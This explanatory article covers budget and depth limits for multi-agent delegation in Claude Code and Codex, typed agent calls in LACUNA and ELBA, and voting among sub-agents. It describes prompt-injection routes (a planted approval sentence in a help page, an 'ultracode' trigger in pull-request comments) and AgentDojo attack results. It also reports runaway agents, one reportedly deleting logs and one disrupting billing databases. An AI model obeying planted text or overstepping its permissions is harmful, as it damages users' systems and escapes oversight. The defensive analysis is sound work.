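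Returned shares carry a different risk, which *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) examines. Suppose a parent lends a child 20 calls, hears nothing, takes them back and lends them to another child. If the first child was only slow, both children may spend them. An early version of *Concordat* (2026), a system that subtracts a child's allowance from its parent's, had a simpler flaw. It accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 100 calls could give a child −50 and end up with 150.

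### Do agents delegate well on a fixed budget?

In *AGL-SKILL*, Tsui, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this by giving coding agents a fixed amount of money to improve another agent. In one version, they told the coding agent to spread part of a $10 budget across two sub-agents, which would explore different solutions. On four of five benchmarks, the results were worse than with similar instructions that didn't mention sub-agents. The largest drop was on spreadsheet tasks, from 66.7% to 52.5%. The comparison is rough, because there were at most three runs per setting and the version without sub-agents also includes runs at $5 and $25. On average, the $25 runs scored only 3 points higher than the $5 runs.

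*Singularity-Bench* (2026) compared agents with and without sub-agents, using the same budget and hardware, on a task about running a language model efficiently on four GPUs. When sub-agents were optional, neither GPT-6.1 Sol nor Opus 5.5 started any. When the instructions required at least five subtasks, the result depended on how the agent divided the work. Opus 5.5 kept control of the server and gave each sub-agent that had to run tests its own GPU, so the sub-agents could test their ideas without interfering with each other.

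How a token budget is divided can matter more than the number of agents. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested nine ways of dividing 10,000 tokens between writing a program, running it and reviewing it. On 15 hard coding tasks, the success rate ranged from 6.7% to 93.3%, and it rose with the share for writing. Splits of 80/10/10 and 50/25/25 each solved 14 of the 15 tasks, while splits that gave most of the tokens to reviewing solved almost none. This is probably because a writer with too few tokens can't finish the program, and a reviewer can't do much with an unfinished one.

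## Limits on spawning in Claude Code and Codex, and a reported runaway run

Anthropic and OpenAI have to set limits for users who may never have thought about a budget, whereas researchers running an experiment can choose one for each task. In Claude Code, a model can write a program that starts up to 1,000 agents. Codex was stricter at first, allowing only shallow trees of agents and starting them only on request, but OpenAI has since relaxed this policy.

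### A program that starts agents

Anthropic released dynamic workflows for Claude Code in late May 2026. The user describes a task, and Claude writes a JavaScript program to carry it out. Separate software, called the runtime, runs the program in the background while the user keeps working with Claude.

The program starts agents with three functions. `agent()` starts one agent and returns its answer, `pipeline()` runs the same steps on every item in a list, and `parallel()` starts several agents together and waits for all of them. The rest of the program is ordinary JavaScript, with loops and conditions.

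Suppose a shop has changed its returns period to 30 days and wants to find the help pages that still give the old one. Claude might write this (PAGES and FINDING stand for descriptions of the format each answer must have):

```javascript
export const meta = {
  name: 'check-returns',
  description: 'Find help pages with the old returns period',
}

const list = await agent('List the pages in docs/help.', { schema: PAGES })

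return await pipeline(list.pages, async page => {
  const first = await agent(
    `Does ${page} give a returns period other than 30 days?`,
    { schema: FINDING })
  if (!first || !first.wrong) return first
  return agent(`Check this finding about ${page}: ${first.quote}`,
    { schema: FINDING })
})
```

If there are 200 pages and 30 of them look wrong, the program starts 231 agents: one to list the pages, 200 to read them and 30 to check the findings. It needs an agent even to list the pages because it can't open files or run commands itself, whereas an RLM's code can search a text directly.

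Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes a much larger job. Jarred Sumner used workflows to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Hundreds of agents worked in parallel, with two reviewers for every file, and a loop then fixed errors until the build and the tests ran clean. Eleven days after the first commit, the result was about 750,000 lines of Rust that passed 99.8% of the existing tests. The job suited this approach unusually well because the old code was already divided into files and came with tests. The new version was not yet in production when Anthropic published the figures.

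Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) gives three reasons for moving the plan into a program. In a long session, Claude may stop early, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It tends to favour its own findings when judging them. It also loses details of the task each time the harness summarizes the history.

A loop over 50 items solves the first problem if the loop is correct. Qwen3-Coder's program for Oolong stopped after about a third of the questions, so a model can skip work in code too. Separate agents help with the other two problems, since a reviewer with a fresh context hasn't seen the author's reasoning. But if both run on the same model, they may still make the same mistakes.

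### What the user approves

How often Claude Code asks for approval depends on the permission mode. In manual mode, it asks before every run, unless the user has turned off the prompt for a saved workflow. The user sees the planned phases and can read the program. In auto mode, where a classifier reviews agents' actions, it asks only before the user's first workflow. It doesn't ask if the user has bypassed permissions. It also doesn't ask if another program started the session, but the session's ordinary permission rules can still block the launch.

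Even a careful user can't tell from the help-page program whether it will start 20 agents or 900. Anthropic therefore also gives Claude a target number of agents when it writes the program. The default is fewer than ten, or fewer than five on the cheapest paid plan. Earlier versions had no target, and the figure in the launch announcement was "tens to hundreds". Claude can exceed the target if the task needs more. A warning appears when a run schedules more than 25 agents or its projected use passes 1.5 million tokens, but the run continues unless the user stops it.

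A setting called ultracode lets Claude start workflows without being asked, sometimes several for one request. It also turns off the warning, the approval in auto mode, and the limit on how many ordinary sub-agents can run at once. Anthropic reasons that anyone who turns the setting on has already agreed to large runs. That makes sense for a single big task, but users can also make ultracode the default for every session, including those with only small requests.

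### A thousand agents per run

The runtime allows at most 16 agents at once and 1,000 per run, though the user can set the first limit anywhere from 1 to 256. It also returns an error for any list of more than 4,096 items. Anthropic chose this over silently shortening the list, which would drop work without the program detecting it. A list of 2,000 items passes this check but still needs more agents than one run allows.

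The 1,000-agent ceiling will stop an endless loop, but it still allows a very expensive run. If each of 1,000 agents uses 100,000 tokens and takes three minutes, the run uses 100 million tokens and takes a little over three hours. The ceiling applies to each run separately, so a session that starts three workflows could have 3,000 agents.

In June 2026, Anthropic told users they could cap a workflow's tokens by writing something like "use 10k tokens" in the request. The October reference documentation lists no token cap among the runtime's limits. It advises users to try a workflow on a small part of the job first and watch each agent's token use. Agents run on the session's model unless the user or the program specifies another, so a user whose session runs on an expensive model pays that model's price even for simple steps like listing files.

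The runtime saves some money by letting agents with the same model, tools and settings share cached text, since they start from identical instructions. When a program starts many such agents together, the runtime delays the rest until the first begins to respond, for up to five seconds by default. Suppose the shared instructions are 20,000 tokens long and cached text costs a tenth of the usual price. Without the delay, the instructions for sixteen agents starting at the same moment would be billed as 320,000 tokens. With it, they cost the equivalent of 50,000.

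### Fixed formats and missing answers

A program can't easily use a rambling answer, so a call to `agent()` can include a schema that describes the data the agent must return. The runtime first checks the schema for contradictions it can prove, such as a required field that the same schema forbids. If the agent's answer still doesn't match the schema after five attempts, the call fails.

A schema checks only the form of an answer. If the first agent looks in the wrong folder and returns an empty list, the list still passes the check. The program then has no pages to check, and the run ends without reporting any outdated ones.

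If an agent fails without answering, the program gets `null`, the same value that can hide unchecked claims in a research report. `pipeline()` keeps each `null` in the list, but if the program then filters them out, a job on 200 pages with three failures returns 197 reports and no mention of the failures. Codex's tool for tables is safer here because, according to OpenAI, it marks a row with an error in the finished file if the worker exits without reporting a result.

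If an agent stops producing output, the runtime restarts it from the same prompt, up to five times. Each new attempt has no record of the earlier ones, but their changes to files remain, so an agent that added a line to a file before stalling could add it again. If all six attempts stall inside a `pipeline()`, the run continues without that agent's answer. If the program was waiting for the agent directly, as the help-page program waits for its list of pages, the whole run ends with an error.

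### Restarting a run

The runtime saves the result of every agent that finishes. When the user relaunches a run, the program starts again from the beginning, but calls to agents that already finished can return their saved results without running the agents again. Whether they can depends on the order in which the agents started.

Anthropic gives an example with four agents, started in the order A, B, C, D, of which B fails:

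| Agent | First run | Relaunch |
|---|---|---|
| A | Finished | Returns its saved result |
| B | Failed | Runs again |
| C | Finished | Runs again |
| D | Finished | Runs again |

C and D run again even if they had nothing to do with B. Anthropic doesn't explain the rule, but it is cautious, since B's new answer might be part of D's prompt, or B might edit a file that C reads, and the runtime can't easily rule this out. When the tasks are independent, the reruns are wasteful. A relaunch repeats 198 of 200 agents if the third one fails, but only two if the 199th fails. A program can avoid the relaunch by checking for `null` and retrying the failed item itself.

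Changing the order of the agents has a similar effect. If the user edits the program so that they start in the order A, C, B, D instead of A, B, C, D, C is now in B's place, so the runtime runs C, B and D again even though their prompts haven't changed.

When a user stops a whole run and relaunches it, the finished agents keep their results and the ones that were still working start over. Stopping one agent by hand, unlike stopping the whole run, counts as a failure, so everything that started after it runs again on a relaunch. A user who spots one stuck agent and plans to relaunch may therefore save money by stopping the whole run.

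This is also why the runtime raises an error when a program tries to read the clock or generate a random number. If a program put the current time in its prompts, every prompt would be different on the relaunch, and none of the saved results could be reused. If it picked 50 pages at random, it would pick a different 50 on the relaunch. A user who needs a date can pass it in as an input, which stays the same.

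Differences in speed can cause the same problem. In the help-page program, the second check of a page can start only when the first has finished, so the starting order depends on which agents are fastest. Anthropic notes that, before version 2.1.305, finished agents could run again if a program started more than one agent per item, even when nobody had edited the program. Differences in timing probably caused this.

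### Text that doesn't count as the user's request

Agents in a workflow follow the user's permission rules. In auto mode, the classifier also checks whether each action fits what the user asked for. Claude Code labels the prompts that a program passes to `agent()` as computed text, so the classifier doesn't treat them as requests from the user.

The help-page program shows why this is sensible. Its last prompt includes `first.quote`, which an agent copied from a help page. If someone had added a sentence to that page claiming that the user had approved deleting all the old pages, that sentence could become part of an agent's instructions. If the classifier then took those instructions for the user's own words, anyone who could edit a help page could approve deletions on the user's behalf.

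The label doesn't stop the agent from reading the sentence and trying to obey it. Anthropic also suggests reserving risky actions for agents that don't read untrusted text. This works best if the agents that do read it pass on only a narrow answer, such as yes or no, because a free-text summary could include the hostile sentence.

Since version 2.1.210, the word "ultracode" in a prompt starts a workflow only if a person typed it. Before that, the word also worked in a comment on a pull request (a proposed change to the code) if the comment reached the session automatically, so an outsider could have started a run that the user paid for.

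### One level and six threads in Codex

Codex had much tighter limits, according to OpenAI's June 2026 documentation. It started sub-agents only when the user explicitly asked. By default, those sub-agents could not start others (a depth of 1), and at most six agent threads could be open at once.

OpenAI's reason was that deeper nesting can turn a broad instruction into "repeated fan-out", which uses more tokens, time and computing power on the user's machine. If a user asks Codex to review ten modules and to use sub-agents freely, it starts ten sub-agents at depth 1. At depth 2, each of those might split its module into ten parts, for a total of 110 sub-agents.

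Codex's table tool also had a time limit, which was 30 minutes per worker by default. This stops a stuck worker but does little to limit the whole job. With 300 rows and six workers at a time, the job could take 25 hours without any worker exceeding its limit.

Sub-agents in Codex inherit the parent's sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections their commands can use. They also inherit choices the user makes during the session, including `--yolo`, which turns off both the sandbox and requests for approval. These choices override the defaults in the sub-agent's own settings file, so a reviewer sub-agent whose file makes it read-only could apparently still edit files in a `--yolo` session.

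If a sub-agent needs new approval while the user is at the keyboard, Codex shows the request with the name of the thread that made it. In an automated run, where nobody can approve the request, the action fails and the parent gets the error. Sub-agents inherit their parent's permissions, so a user who has approved something for the session doesn't have to approve it again for each child. But this also means that each new agent can do as much damage as its parent unless someone has restricted it.

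### Later changes to both products

OpenAI soon gave Codex more freedom to delegate. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*, the version released on June 22, 2026 introduced three delegation modes. One barred Codex from delegating, one let it delegate only on request, and one let it delegate whenever it judged that useful.

The same version added a token budget shared by all the agents in a thread. Cached text counts in full, so the budget measures how much the models read and write, not what the user pays. Codex gives reminders as the budget runs low and aborts the turn when nothing is left. The parent can't use that aborted turn to combine whatever its sub-agents finished, although Vaughan suggests it can. It would have to respond to the reminders or hold some tokens back, like the root in the earlier example that kept 15 of its 100 calls. A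 user can get around the budget by forking a thread, because each fork has its own budget.

By September 2026, OpenAI described a somewhat different arrangement, in which ChatGPT could delegate without being asked at its highest reasoning setting, Ultra. At other settings it needed a request, but for Codex on a user's own machine, the request could also come from a project's `AGENTS.md` file of instructions for agents. A project downloaded from a stranger may therefore include an instruction to start sub-agents. In Vaughan's account, by contrast, an `AGENTS.md` file could not trigger delegation in the request-only mode.

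The September list of Codex's sub-agent settings has an on-off switch and a concurrency cap, but no depth limit. Codex chooses the cap if the user doesn't, so six is no longer a documented default. A walkthrough on the Chinese developer site CSDN quotes Codex's newer instructions to the model, which state that a spawned agent can spawn its own sub-agents. OpenAI's API reference, *Agents*, also lists only a switch and a concurrency cap for sub-agents.

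Claude Code changed in the same direction. Kno2gether's guide to the feature says that from June 9, 2026, version 2.1.172 let sub-agents start their own sub-agents, down to depth 5, without any special setting. Kno2gether attributes the depth limit to an announcement by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, and notes that Anthropic's documentation still said at the time that sub-agents couldn't do this. If each agent started five children, five levels would produce the 3,906-agent tree described at the beginning.

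This feature concerns sub-agents that Claude requests one by one. Anthropic distinguishes these from workflows, in which a script coordinates the work instead of Claude. For workflows, the documentation doesn't state whether an agent's own sub-agents count toward the limit of 1,000. If they don't, a workflow could start many more agents than the limit suggests.

The documented limits compare as follows. The token budget in the middle column comes from Vaughan.

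| Limit | Claude Code workflows, October 2026 | Codex, June 2026 | Codex, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | 16 | 6 | Codex chooses |
| Agents in total | 1,000 per run | None listed | None listed |
| Depth | None listed | 1 | None listed |
| Time | None for the whole run | 30 minutes per worker, table tool only | None listed |
| Tokens | Warning at 1.5 million | Optional shared budget | None listed |

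Claude subscribers also have a usage limit, which works as a rough spending cap. A workflow that reaches the limit in an interactive session pauses and resumes automatically after the reset, up to twice. This preserves the work already done, but a forgotten run could also use up the next period's allowance.

### Three expensive runs

Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, reports that on July 10, 2026, one request to check a user interface led Codex to launch 826 child tasks at an estimated cost of $78,000. The article doesn't name the user or identify where the disclosure appeared, so the account is unconfirmed.

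If the figures are right, the average task cost about $94. A spending limit of $1,000 would have stopped the run after ten or eleven tasks. A limit of 50 agents would have stopped it at about $4,700, but Claude Code's limit of 1,000 would not have stopped it. Cross blames the lack of a depth limit or a step limit. A depth limit would have helped only if the child tasks started tasks of their own, because a single agent can start 826 children at depth 1. The article doesn't say how long the run took, so it's unclear whether a time limit would have helped.

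In *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, Churchill (2026) retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. A financial company's agent for resolving account anomalies came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and running up about $50,000 in charges. It also disrupted live transactions, because it could write directly to the billing databases.

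The runaway run was apparently a loop in one agent, so limits on depth or on the number of agents would not have stopped it. The calls cost about $3.33 each, so a cap of 200 calls would have kept the bill under $700. A spending limit would have worked equally well. A time limit would have been too slow, since even ten minutes at that pace cost more than $8,000.

The agent made more than four calls a second, which is too fast for expensive model calls made one at a time. Probably either each attempt set off several calls at once, or many of the calls went to other paid services. If so, a limit on calls would have been more effective than a limit on the agent's own steps. A spending limit would not have undone the damage to the transactions. Preventing that damage would have required narrower permissions, such as letting the agent only propose corrections for a person to apply.

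A run can also become expensive with few agents and no obvious fault. In *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, rulestack reports that a single prompt ran for 23 hours and that 22 long-lived agents used 2.34 billion of the tokens, an average of about 106 million each. Much of that was probably the agents' own histories, which they reread at every step. A limit on time or tokens would have stopped these agents, whereas a limit of 25 agents would not. Regularly replacing them with new agents would have kept the histories short.

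## Checking generated programs before they run: LACUNA and typed agent calls

The limits in Claude Code and Codex act during a run, when agents may already have spent money or changed files. A compiler can catch some mistakes before any of the program runs.

It does this with types. A type describes what kind of value a piece of code produces. `3 + 4` has the type `Int` (a whole number), `"kettle"` has the type `String` (a piece of text), and `List[String]` is the type of a list of strings. In languages such as Scala and Haskell, the compiler works out the type of every part before the program runs and rejects the program if the parts don't fit, for example if the code divides a string by a number. Python, the language RLMs write in, detects such an error only when it reaches the faulty line, after the earlier lines have run.

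### A typed agent call

A group at EPFL in Lausanne that includes Martin Odersky, the designer of Scala, applied this check to code that a model writes. In their system, *LACUNA*, a program can contain the call `agent[T](task)`, where `task` is a plain-language request and `T` is the type of result the program needs at that point.

1. When the run reaches the call, the software sends the model the task, the type, the surrounding code, and a list of the variables it can use.
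2. The model writes Scala code to fill the place of the call.
3. The compiler checks this code as if a programmer had typed it there.
4. If the code produces a `T`, it runs. If not, the model gets the compiler's error messages and tries again, up to a set number of attempts.

Tools are ordinary functions, so the compiler also checks how the code uses them.

The shop with 1,000 customer messages could write:

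```scala
enum Kind { case Billing, Delivery, Fault, Other }

val totals: Map[Kind, Int] = agent("Count the messages of each kind.")
```

`Map[Kind, Int]` is a table that pairs each kind with a whole number. The model might fill the call with this code:

```scala
val labels = messages.map(m => agent[Kind](s"What kind of message is this? $m"))
labels.groupBy(identity).map((kind, group) => (kind, group.size))
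```

The first line makes a smaller agent call of type `Kind` for each message. For a complaint about a broken kettle, the model only has to write `Kind.Fault`. The second line counts the labels. The shop's Python program had to test for answers outside the four categories, but here such an answer can't get into `labels`. The compiler rejects `Kind.Refund` because no such kind exists, and `"fault"` because it is a string, not a `Kind`.

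This run needs 1,001 model calls and at least as many compiler runs, and LACUNA's developers concede that loops like this are expensive. The program could instead request a function of type `String => Kind` once and reuse it without further model calls. But here the function would probably be a keyword rule, like the ones RLMs wrote when they had no sub-calls.

### What the compiler rejects

Suppose a variable `balance` holds 100, and the program asks for code that subtracts 50 and returns the new balance as an `Int`. In an example from *LACUNA*, the model writes:

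```scala
balance -= 50
s"remaining: $balance"
```

The second line produces a `String`, so the compiler rejects both lines and the balance stays at 100. Python would have subtracted the 50 first. The compiler also rejects code that uses an undefined variable or handles only some of the possible cases.

This protection covers one piece of code at a time. If the model had written `balance -= 50` and then a call to `agent[Int]`, both lines would compile and the subtraction would run. If the inner call then used up its attempts, the program would get an error after the balance had already dropped to 50.

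An optional layer restricts which resources the code can reach. Access to a file or a network connection is a value, called a capability, and code can use the resource only if it holds that value. Code that holds a capability for a file but none for a network connection can read the file but can't send it anywhere, even if the file contains instructions to do so. This works only in a restricted form of Scala. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) explains that agents' code must not use features such as type casts and reflection, because they could make the compiler lose track of a capability.

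The EPFL group tested this layer with AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the data an agent reads. Seven of 949 attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and one of 949 against o4-mini. The group notes that capabilities can't stop an attacker from getting the model to misuse a tool that the task needs.

### LACUNA's other tests

About 400 small test programs confirmed that the compiler accepts and rejects generated code as intended. On BrowseComp-Plus, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the code that DeepSeek-v4-flash wrote, and two thirds of the questions needed no retry. The group concludes that checking doesn't reduce accuracy, but didn't run the same agent without the check.

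The other large test, τ²-bench, consists of conversations with simulated customers. With DeepSeek-v4-flash, LACUNA solved 76.0% of the 392 tasks, and an ordinary agent with structured tool calls solved 90.0%. *LACUNA* describes the two as "on par", although the difference is about 55 tasks. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, LACUNA solved 29.1% and the ordinary agent solved 33.2%.

Part of the difficulty was writing Scala that would compile. The compiler rejected 22.4% of DeepSeek's code on the retail tasks, where LACUNA trailed by 22 points. It rejected 3.2% of Gemini's code on the retail tasks but 89% on the telecom tasks. The group suspects that models have seen less Scala than Python in training. The test can't show how much the type check lowered scores, because the ordinary agent wrote no code. Measuring that would require a third agent that writes code without a type check.

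### Policies that sub-agents inherit

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses Haskell, where a function's type also shows whether it can affect anything outside the program. If an agent call has the type `Int`, the generated code can calculate a number but can't delete a file, because code that accesses files has a different type.

For less restricted jobs, a programmer defines a new type of action. In the paper's main example, an agent compiles a bibliography whose entries must all come from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The type `BibIO` allows only three actions: searching DBLP, fetching an entry, and adding a fetched entry to a file. The agent can still sort and filter entries with ordinary code, but it can't write an entry of its own.

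Generated code can start sub-agents, and the same restriction applies to them. An agent call inside a `BibIO` program must have a type that fits there, so a parent can give a child fewer powers than it has, but not more.

### A depth bound on each call

In the formal model, every agent call carries a return type *t* and a bound *n* on the depth of calls below it:

agentₜⁿ : Defs → Prompt → Option t

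`Defs` is the set of functions the generated code may use. `Option t` means the caller gets either a value of type *t* or `Nothing`, and has to handle both.

For a call with bound *n*, the model writes a program whose own agent calls have bounds of at most *n* − 1. If the program has the right type, it replaces the call. Otherwise the call returns `Nothing`, as does every call with bound 0. A root call with bound 3 can therefore lead to calls with bound 2, and those to calls with bound 1. Calls with bound 1 can still produce working code, but any agent call in that code returns `Nothing`. If the root is at depth 0, the deepest working agents are at depth 2, one less than the root's bound.

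Zhou and colleagues prove that every guarantee the host language's types provide for ordinary programs also holds for programs with agent calls. They define a trace as the sequence of tool calls with visible effects in a run. A guarantee is a condition on traces, such as writing only DBLP entries, that every program of a given type meets.

The proof translates each agent call into an ordinary function *a* of the host language:

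a⁰ = Nothing

aⁿ⁺¹ = ask the model for a program; if it has type t, replace its agent calls with a⁰, …, aⁿ and run it; otherwise return Nothing

The proof needs the depth bound here so that each function relies only on functions with smaller bounds, which keeps the definition from being circular. The rest of the proof is by induction on the bound. At bound 0, the agent call and its translation both return `Nothing`. At bound *n* + 1, both receive the same program from the model, and by the previous step the calls inside it behave the same as their translations. The translated program therefore has the same type and the same traces as the original. Since it contains no agent calls, the language's own guarantee applies to it, and so also to the original.

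The proof holds even if the model is incompetent or hostile, as long as it keeps to the depth bound and always gives the same answer to the same request. Real models often vary their answers, but Zhou and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for the guarantees they study, and that a program could store and reuse answers where it does. The host language has to meet stricter conditions. Its type checker must be correct, and the generated code must not use the Haskell features that let a program bypass the type system. The programmer's library matters too, because the compiler would still accept the result if the function that fetches DBLP entries garbled them.

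ELBA, the software that implements this design, departs from the formal model in one respect. A call that keeps failing the type check raises an error instead of returning `Nothing`.

### Experiments with ELBA

In 100 bibliography tasks with Claude Sonnet 5, ELBA wrote 925 citations with no wrong authors, years or DOIs (the identifiers of publications). An ordinary agent with web search made such errors in 19 of its 1,002 citations and used 65 times as many input tokens. ELBA's better source, the bibliography database DBLP, probably explains much of its accuracy. As Zhou and colleagues point out, a single tool that fetches a DBLP entry and writes it to the file would also prevent invented entries, but the agent then couldn't use code to select among DBLP entries.

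They also compared ELBA with CaMeL, another defence against hidden instructions, on the 21 Slack tasks in AgentDojo. With security policies on and no attack, ELBA completed 8 to 10 tasks, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. ELBA took about three times as long. All four models resisted every attack even without policies, so the researchers simulated a worse case in which sub-agents received the attacker's text as their entire instructions. The table covers 735 runs per model and setting.

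| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no policy | Attacks that succeeded, policy | Tasks completed, no policy | Tasks completed, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 310 | 0 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 275 | 0 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 114 | 0 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 195 | 0 | 494 | 294 |

The policies stopped every attack, excluding 29 runs that the benchmark counted as successful attacks but the researchers judged harmless after reviewing them by hand. The policies also blocked a lot of legitimate work. Some policies are enforced while the program runs. The library behind them checks where data came from and stops the program with an error if it breaks a rule.

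### A million calls at depth 1

A compiler would accept this line:

```scala
(1 to 1000000).map(i => agent[Kind](s"What kind is message $i?"))
```

A program can have the correct type and a depth of 1 but still make a million model calls, which cost $1,000 at a tenth of a cent each. The theorem in *Language-Based Agent Control* doesn't help here. Its traces record tool calls but not model calls, so a program that calls the model once can have the same trace as one that calls it a million times.

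It is easy to miss this gap between depth and cost. Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, defines a small typed language for agents with a loop that can call itself up to *n* levels deep, and derives a maximum cost of *n* times the dearest call. With 20 steps at $0.01, that is $0.20. The printed proof assumes that each step calls itself at most once, which is true of an ordinary agent loop. But a step that calls itself twice has the same type. The number of model calls could then reach

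2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575

at a cost of about $10,486.

To have a known total number of calls, a program must fix the fan-out as well as the depth. Roy, Ji and colleagues' system splits the text into *k* parts at each of *d* levels and calls the model only on the smallest parts. If ordinary code combines the results, this takes *k*^*d* calls, plus one at the start to identify the type of task, so two parts and four levels require 17 calls. The fixed plan is less flexible. It beat the free-form RLM in all 12 comparisons with the weakest models but in only 6 of 12 with the strongest, which sometimes wrote a better plan of their own.

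### The right type and the wrong answer

The model could also have filled the shop's request with a single line:

```scala
Map(Kind.Billing -> 250, Kind.Delivery -> 250, Kind.Fault -> 250, Kind.Other -> 250)
```

This has the right type, but the model wrote it without reading any messages, and the compiler can't detect that the counts are invented. A bibliography program that does nothing also passes the type check.

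More detailed types would catch some of these errors. The EPFL group suggests types that include conditions, such as requiring a list to have a fixed length. The shop could require the four counts to add up to the number of messages, which would catch a program that skipped some messages but not one that mislabelled them. Output schemas in products such as Claude Code have the same limitation, and they check an agent's answer only after the agent has finished.

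### Hard tasks and endless recursion

An agent in LACUNA can keep writing code that calls `agent` again. The developers warn that a hard task and an accidental infinite recursion "can look the same from the outside". Type checking doesn't distinguish the two, because a child that passes its whole task to another child makes a call with exactly the right type. ELBA's instructions forbid this, but the compiler would accept it.

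A depth limit ends such a chain, but it can also stop useful work. LACUNA has no separate agent loop, so the agent takes another step by writing code that calls `agent` again, and each step adds a level. On BrowseComp-Plus, DeepSeek averaged 5.9 rounds per question. A depth limit of 5, which is generous for delegation in OpenClaw, would have cut off many of its searches.

The EPFL group set the depth limit at 128 for that test. If every call made two more, 128 levels would allow over 10³⁸ calls, so the group also stopped each question after ten minutes. A time limit also stops programs that repeat a calculation forever without calling any agent. Haskell and Scala both accept such programs, and a depth limit has no effect on them. Zhou and colleagues leave guarantees about termination and resource use to future work.

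### Fixed bounds and running caps

If the program fixes the depth bound, the user must choose it before knowing how hard the task is. If the bound is too low, the deepest calls return `Nothing` after the levels above them have used their tokens. But the user knows in advance how deep the run can go, and the compiler requires the calling code to handle a missing result. In ELBA, the bound usually comes from a configuration file, so the user can raise it without rewriting the program.

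LACUNA enforces its cap while the program runs. A call that exceeds the cap raises an error, which ends the program unless other code catches it. Any files the program has already changed stay changed. The user can leave the cap off, which avoids interrupting a hard task but allows endless recursion.

A spending limit requires some arithmetic during the run, because the cost depends on which calls the program makes, but types can still prevent bookkeeping mistakes. In Khan's Rust library, a budget is a value that code can use only once. A parent agent has to split its budget to fund several children, and can't use the original again. The compiler rejected all three attempts to reproduce the earlier fault, in which parallel children overspent a shared budget. An ordinary counter with a correct lock also prevented overspending in all 30 trials, so the main benefit of the type is that it doesn't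 depend on programmers remembering the lock.

The library still leaves money unspent because it estimates costs cautiously. In a test with 40 tasks and a cap of $0.05, it completed 22 tasks for $0.0404 and refused the other 18. At the average price of the completed tasks, the remaining money would have paid for about five more.

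## Wrong answers and bad conduct passed between agents: two experiments of November 2026

A sub-agent can return a value that has the right type but is false. The parent often has little besides the type to judge it by, because it usually receives only a label, a number or a short report, without the reasoning behind it. The software around the agents rarely helps. According to *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), orchestration software for coding agents confirms that an agent followed the protocol and declared itself finished, which doesn't show that its output is correct.

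### A hundred answers at 99% each

Suppose a parent starts 100 children that are each right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that all of them are right is about 37%, the same as for the earlier 1,000 calls at 99.9%.

How much this matters depends on what the parent does with the answers. If the children label customer messages and the parent counts the labels, about one label will be wrong and the totals will be off by about one. But if the children check 100 files for missing authentication and the parent reports that the whole folder is safe, the report is wrong if a child misses the problem in even one file.

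The parent can prevent most of these errors by asking two children about each file, and a third only if the first two disagree. The answer for a file is then wrong only if two children get it wrong, which happens about 0.03% of the time. The chance that all 100 answers are right rises to 97%, and the parent makes about 202 calls instead of 100.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this much further. They used GPT-4.1 mini to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the software kept making new calls until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

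1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With *p* at 0.99, a lead of three votes gives a 36% chance of getting a million moves right, and a lead of four gives 99%. GPT-4.1 mini was more accurate than that, so a lead of three was enough, and the run finished without an error. But the task was unusually easy to vote on, because every prompt contained the strategy and each move had one correct answer that the software could compare exactly. Exact comparison wouldn't work for a task such as summarizing an article, since two good summaries will almost never match word for word.

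### Copies that make the same mistake

Voting works much less well if the voters make the same mistakes. If *N* answers have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about as much as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which deals with competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which count as 2.6. Adding voters can't raise the total above 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

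Measured correlations can be far higher. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models make rough numerical estimates. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers were equivalent to 1.1 independent answers. Between different models the correlation was 0.591. By the same formula, answers from 30 different models would be equivalent to fewer than two independent answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

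Meyerson and colleagues found the opposite. In two test runs over the same 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1 mini got no move wrong both times, so its mistakes were mostly random slips, which voting removes. (In the full run, some moves did produce repeated errors, and discarding overlong or badly formatted answers reduced them.) Voting can't remove a misconception, because every copy of the model has it. If a customer writes that the first kettle never came and the replacement leaks, every copy may choose "fault", and asking again will only repeat the label. If half of the children's 1% error rate comes from items that every copy gets wrong, no number of votes can raise the chance of getting 100 answers right above 61%.

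Giving each voter a different reasoning strategy didn't work as a remedy in *Model Capability Dominates*. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recommends that monitors run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes examining the agents' reasoning instead of counting their answers. To do this, a parent that receives only "safe" would also have to ask each child for evidence, such as the line of code that performs the check.

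A shared defect also limits how safe a tree can be. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Molly Wang, 2026) considers a defect that occurs with probability γ and always causes a disaster. If the agents' separate faults cause a disaster with probability *R*, the total risk is γ + (1 − γ)*R*. Better individual agents can reduce *R*, but the total risk never falls below γ.

### Nine agents and a sepsis classifier

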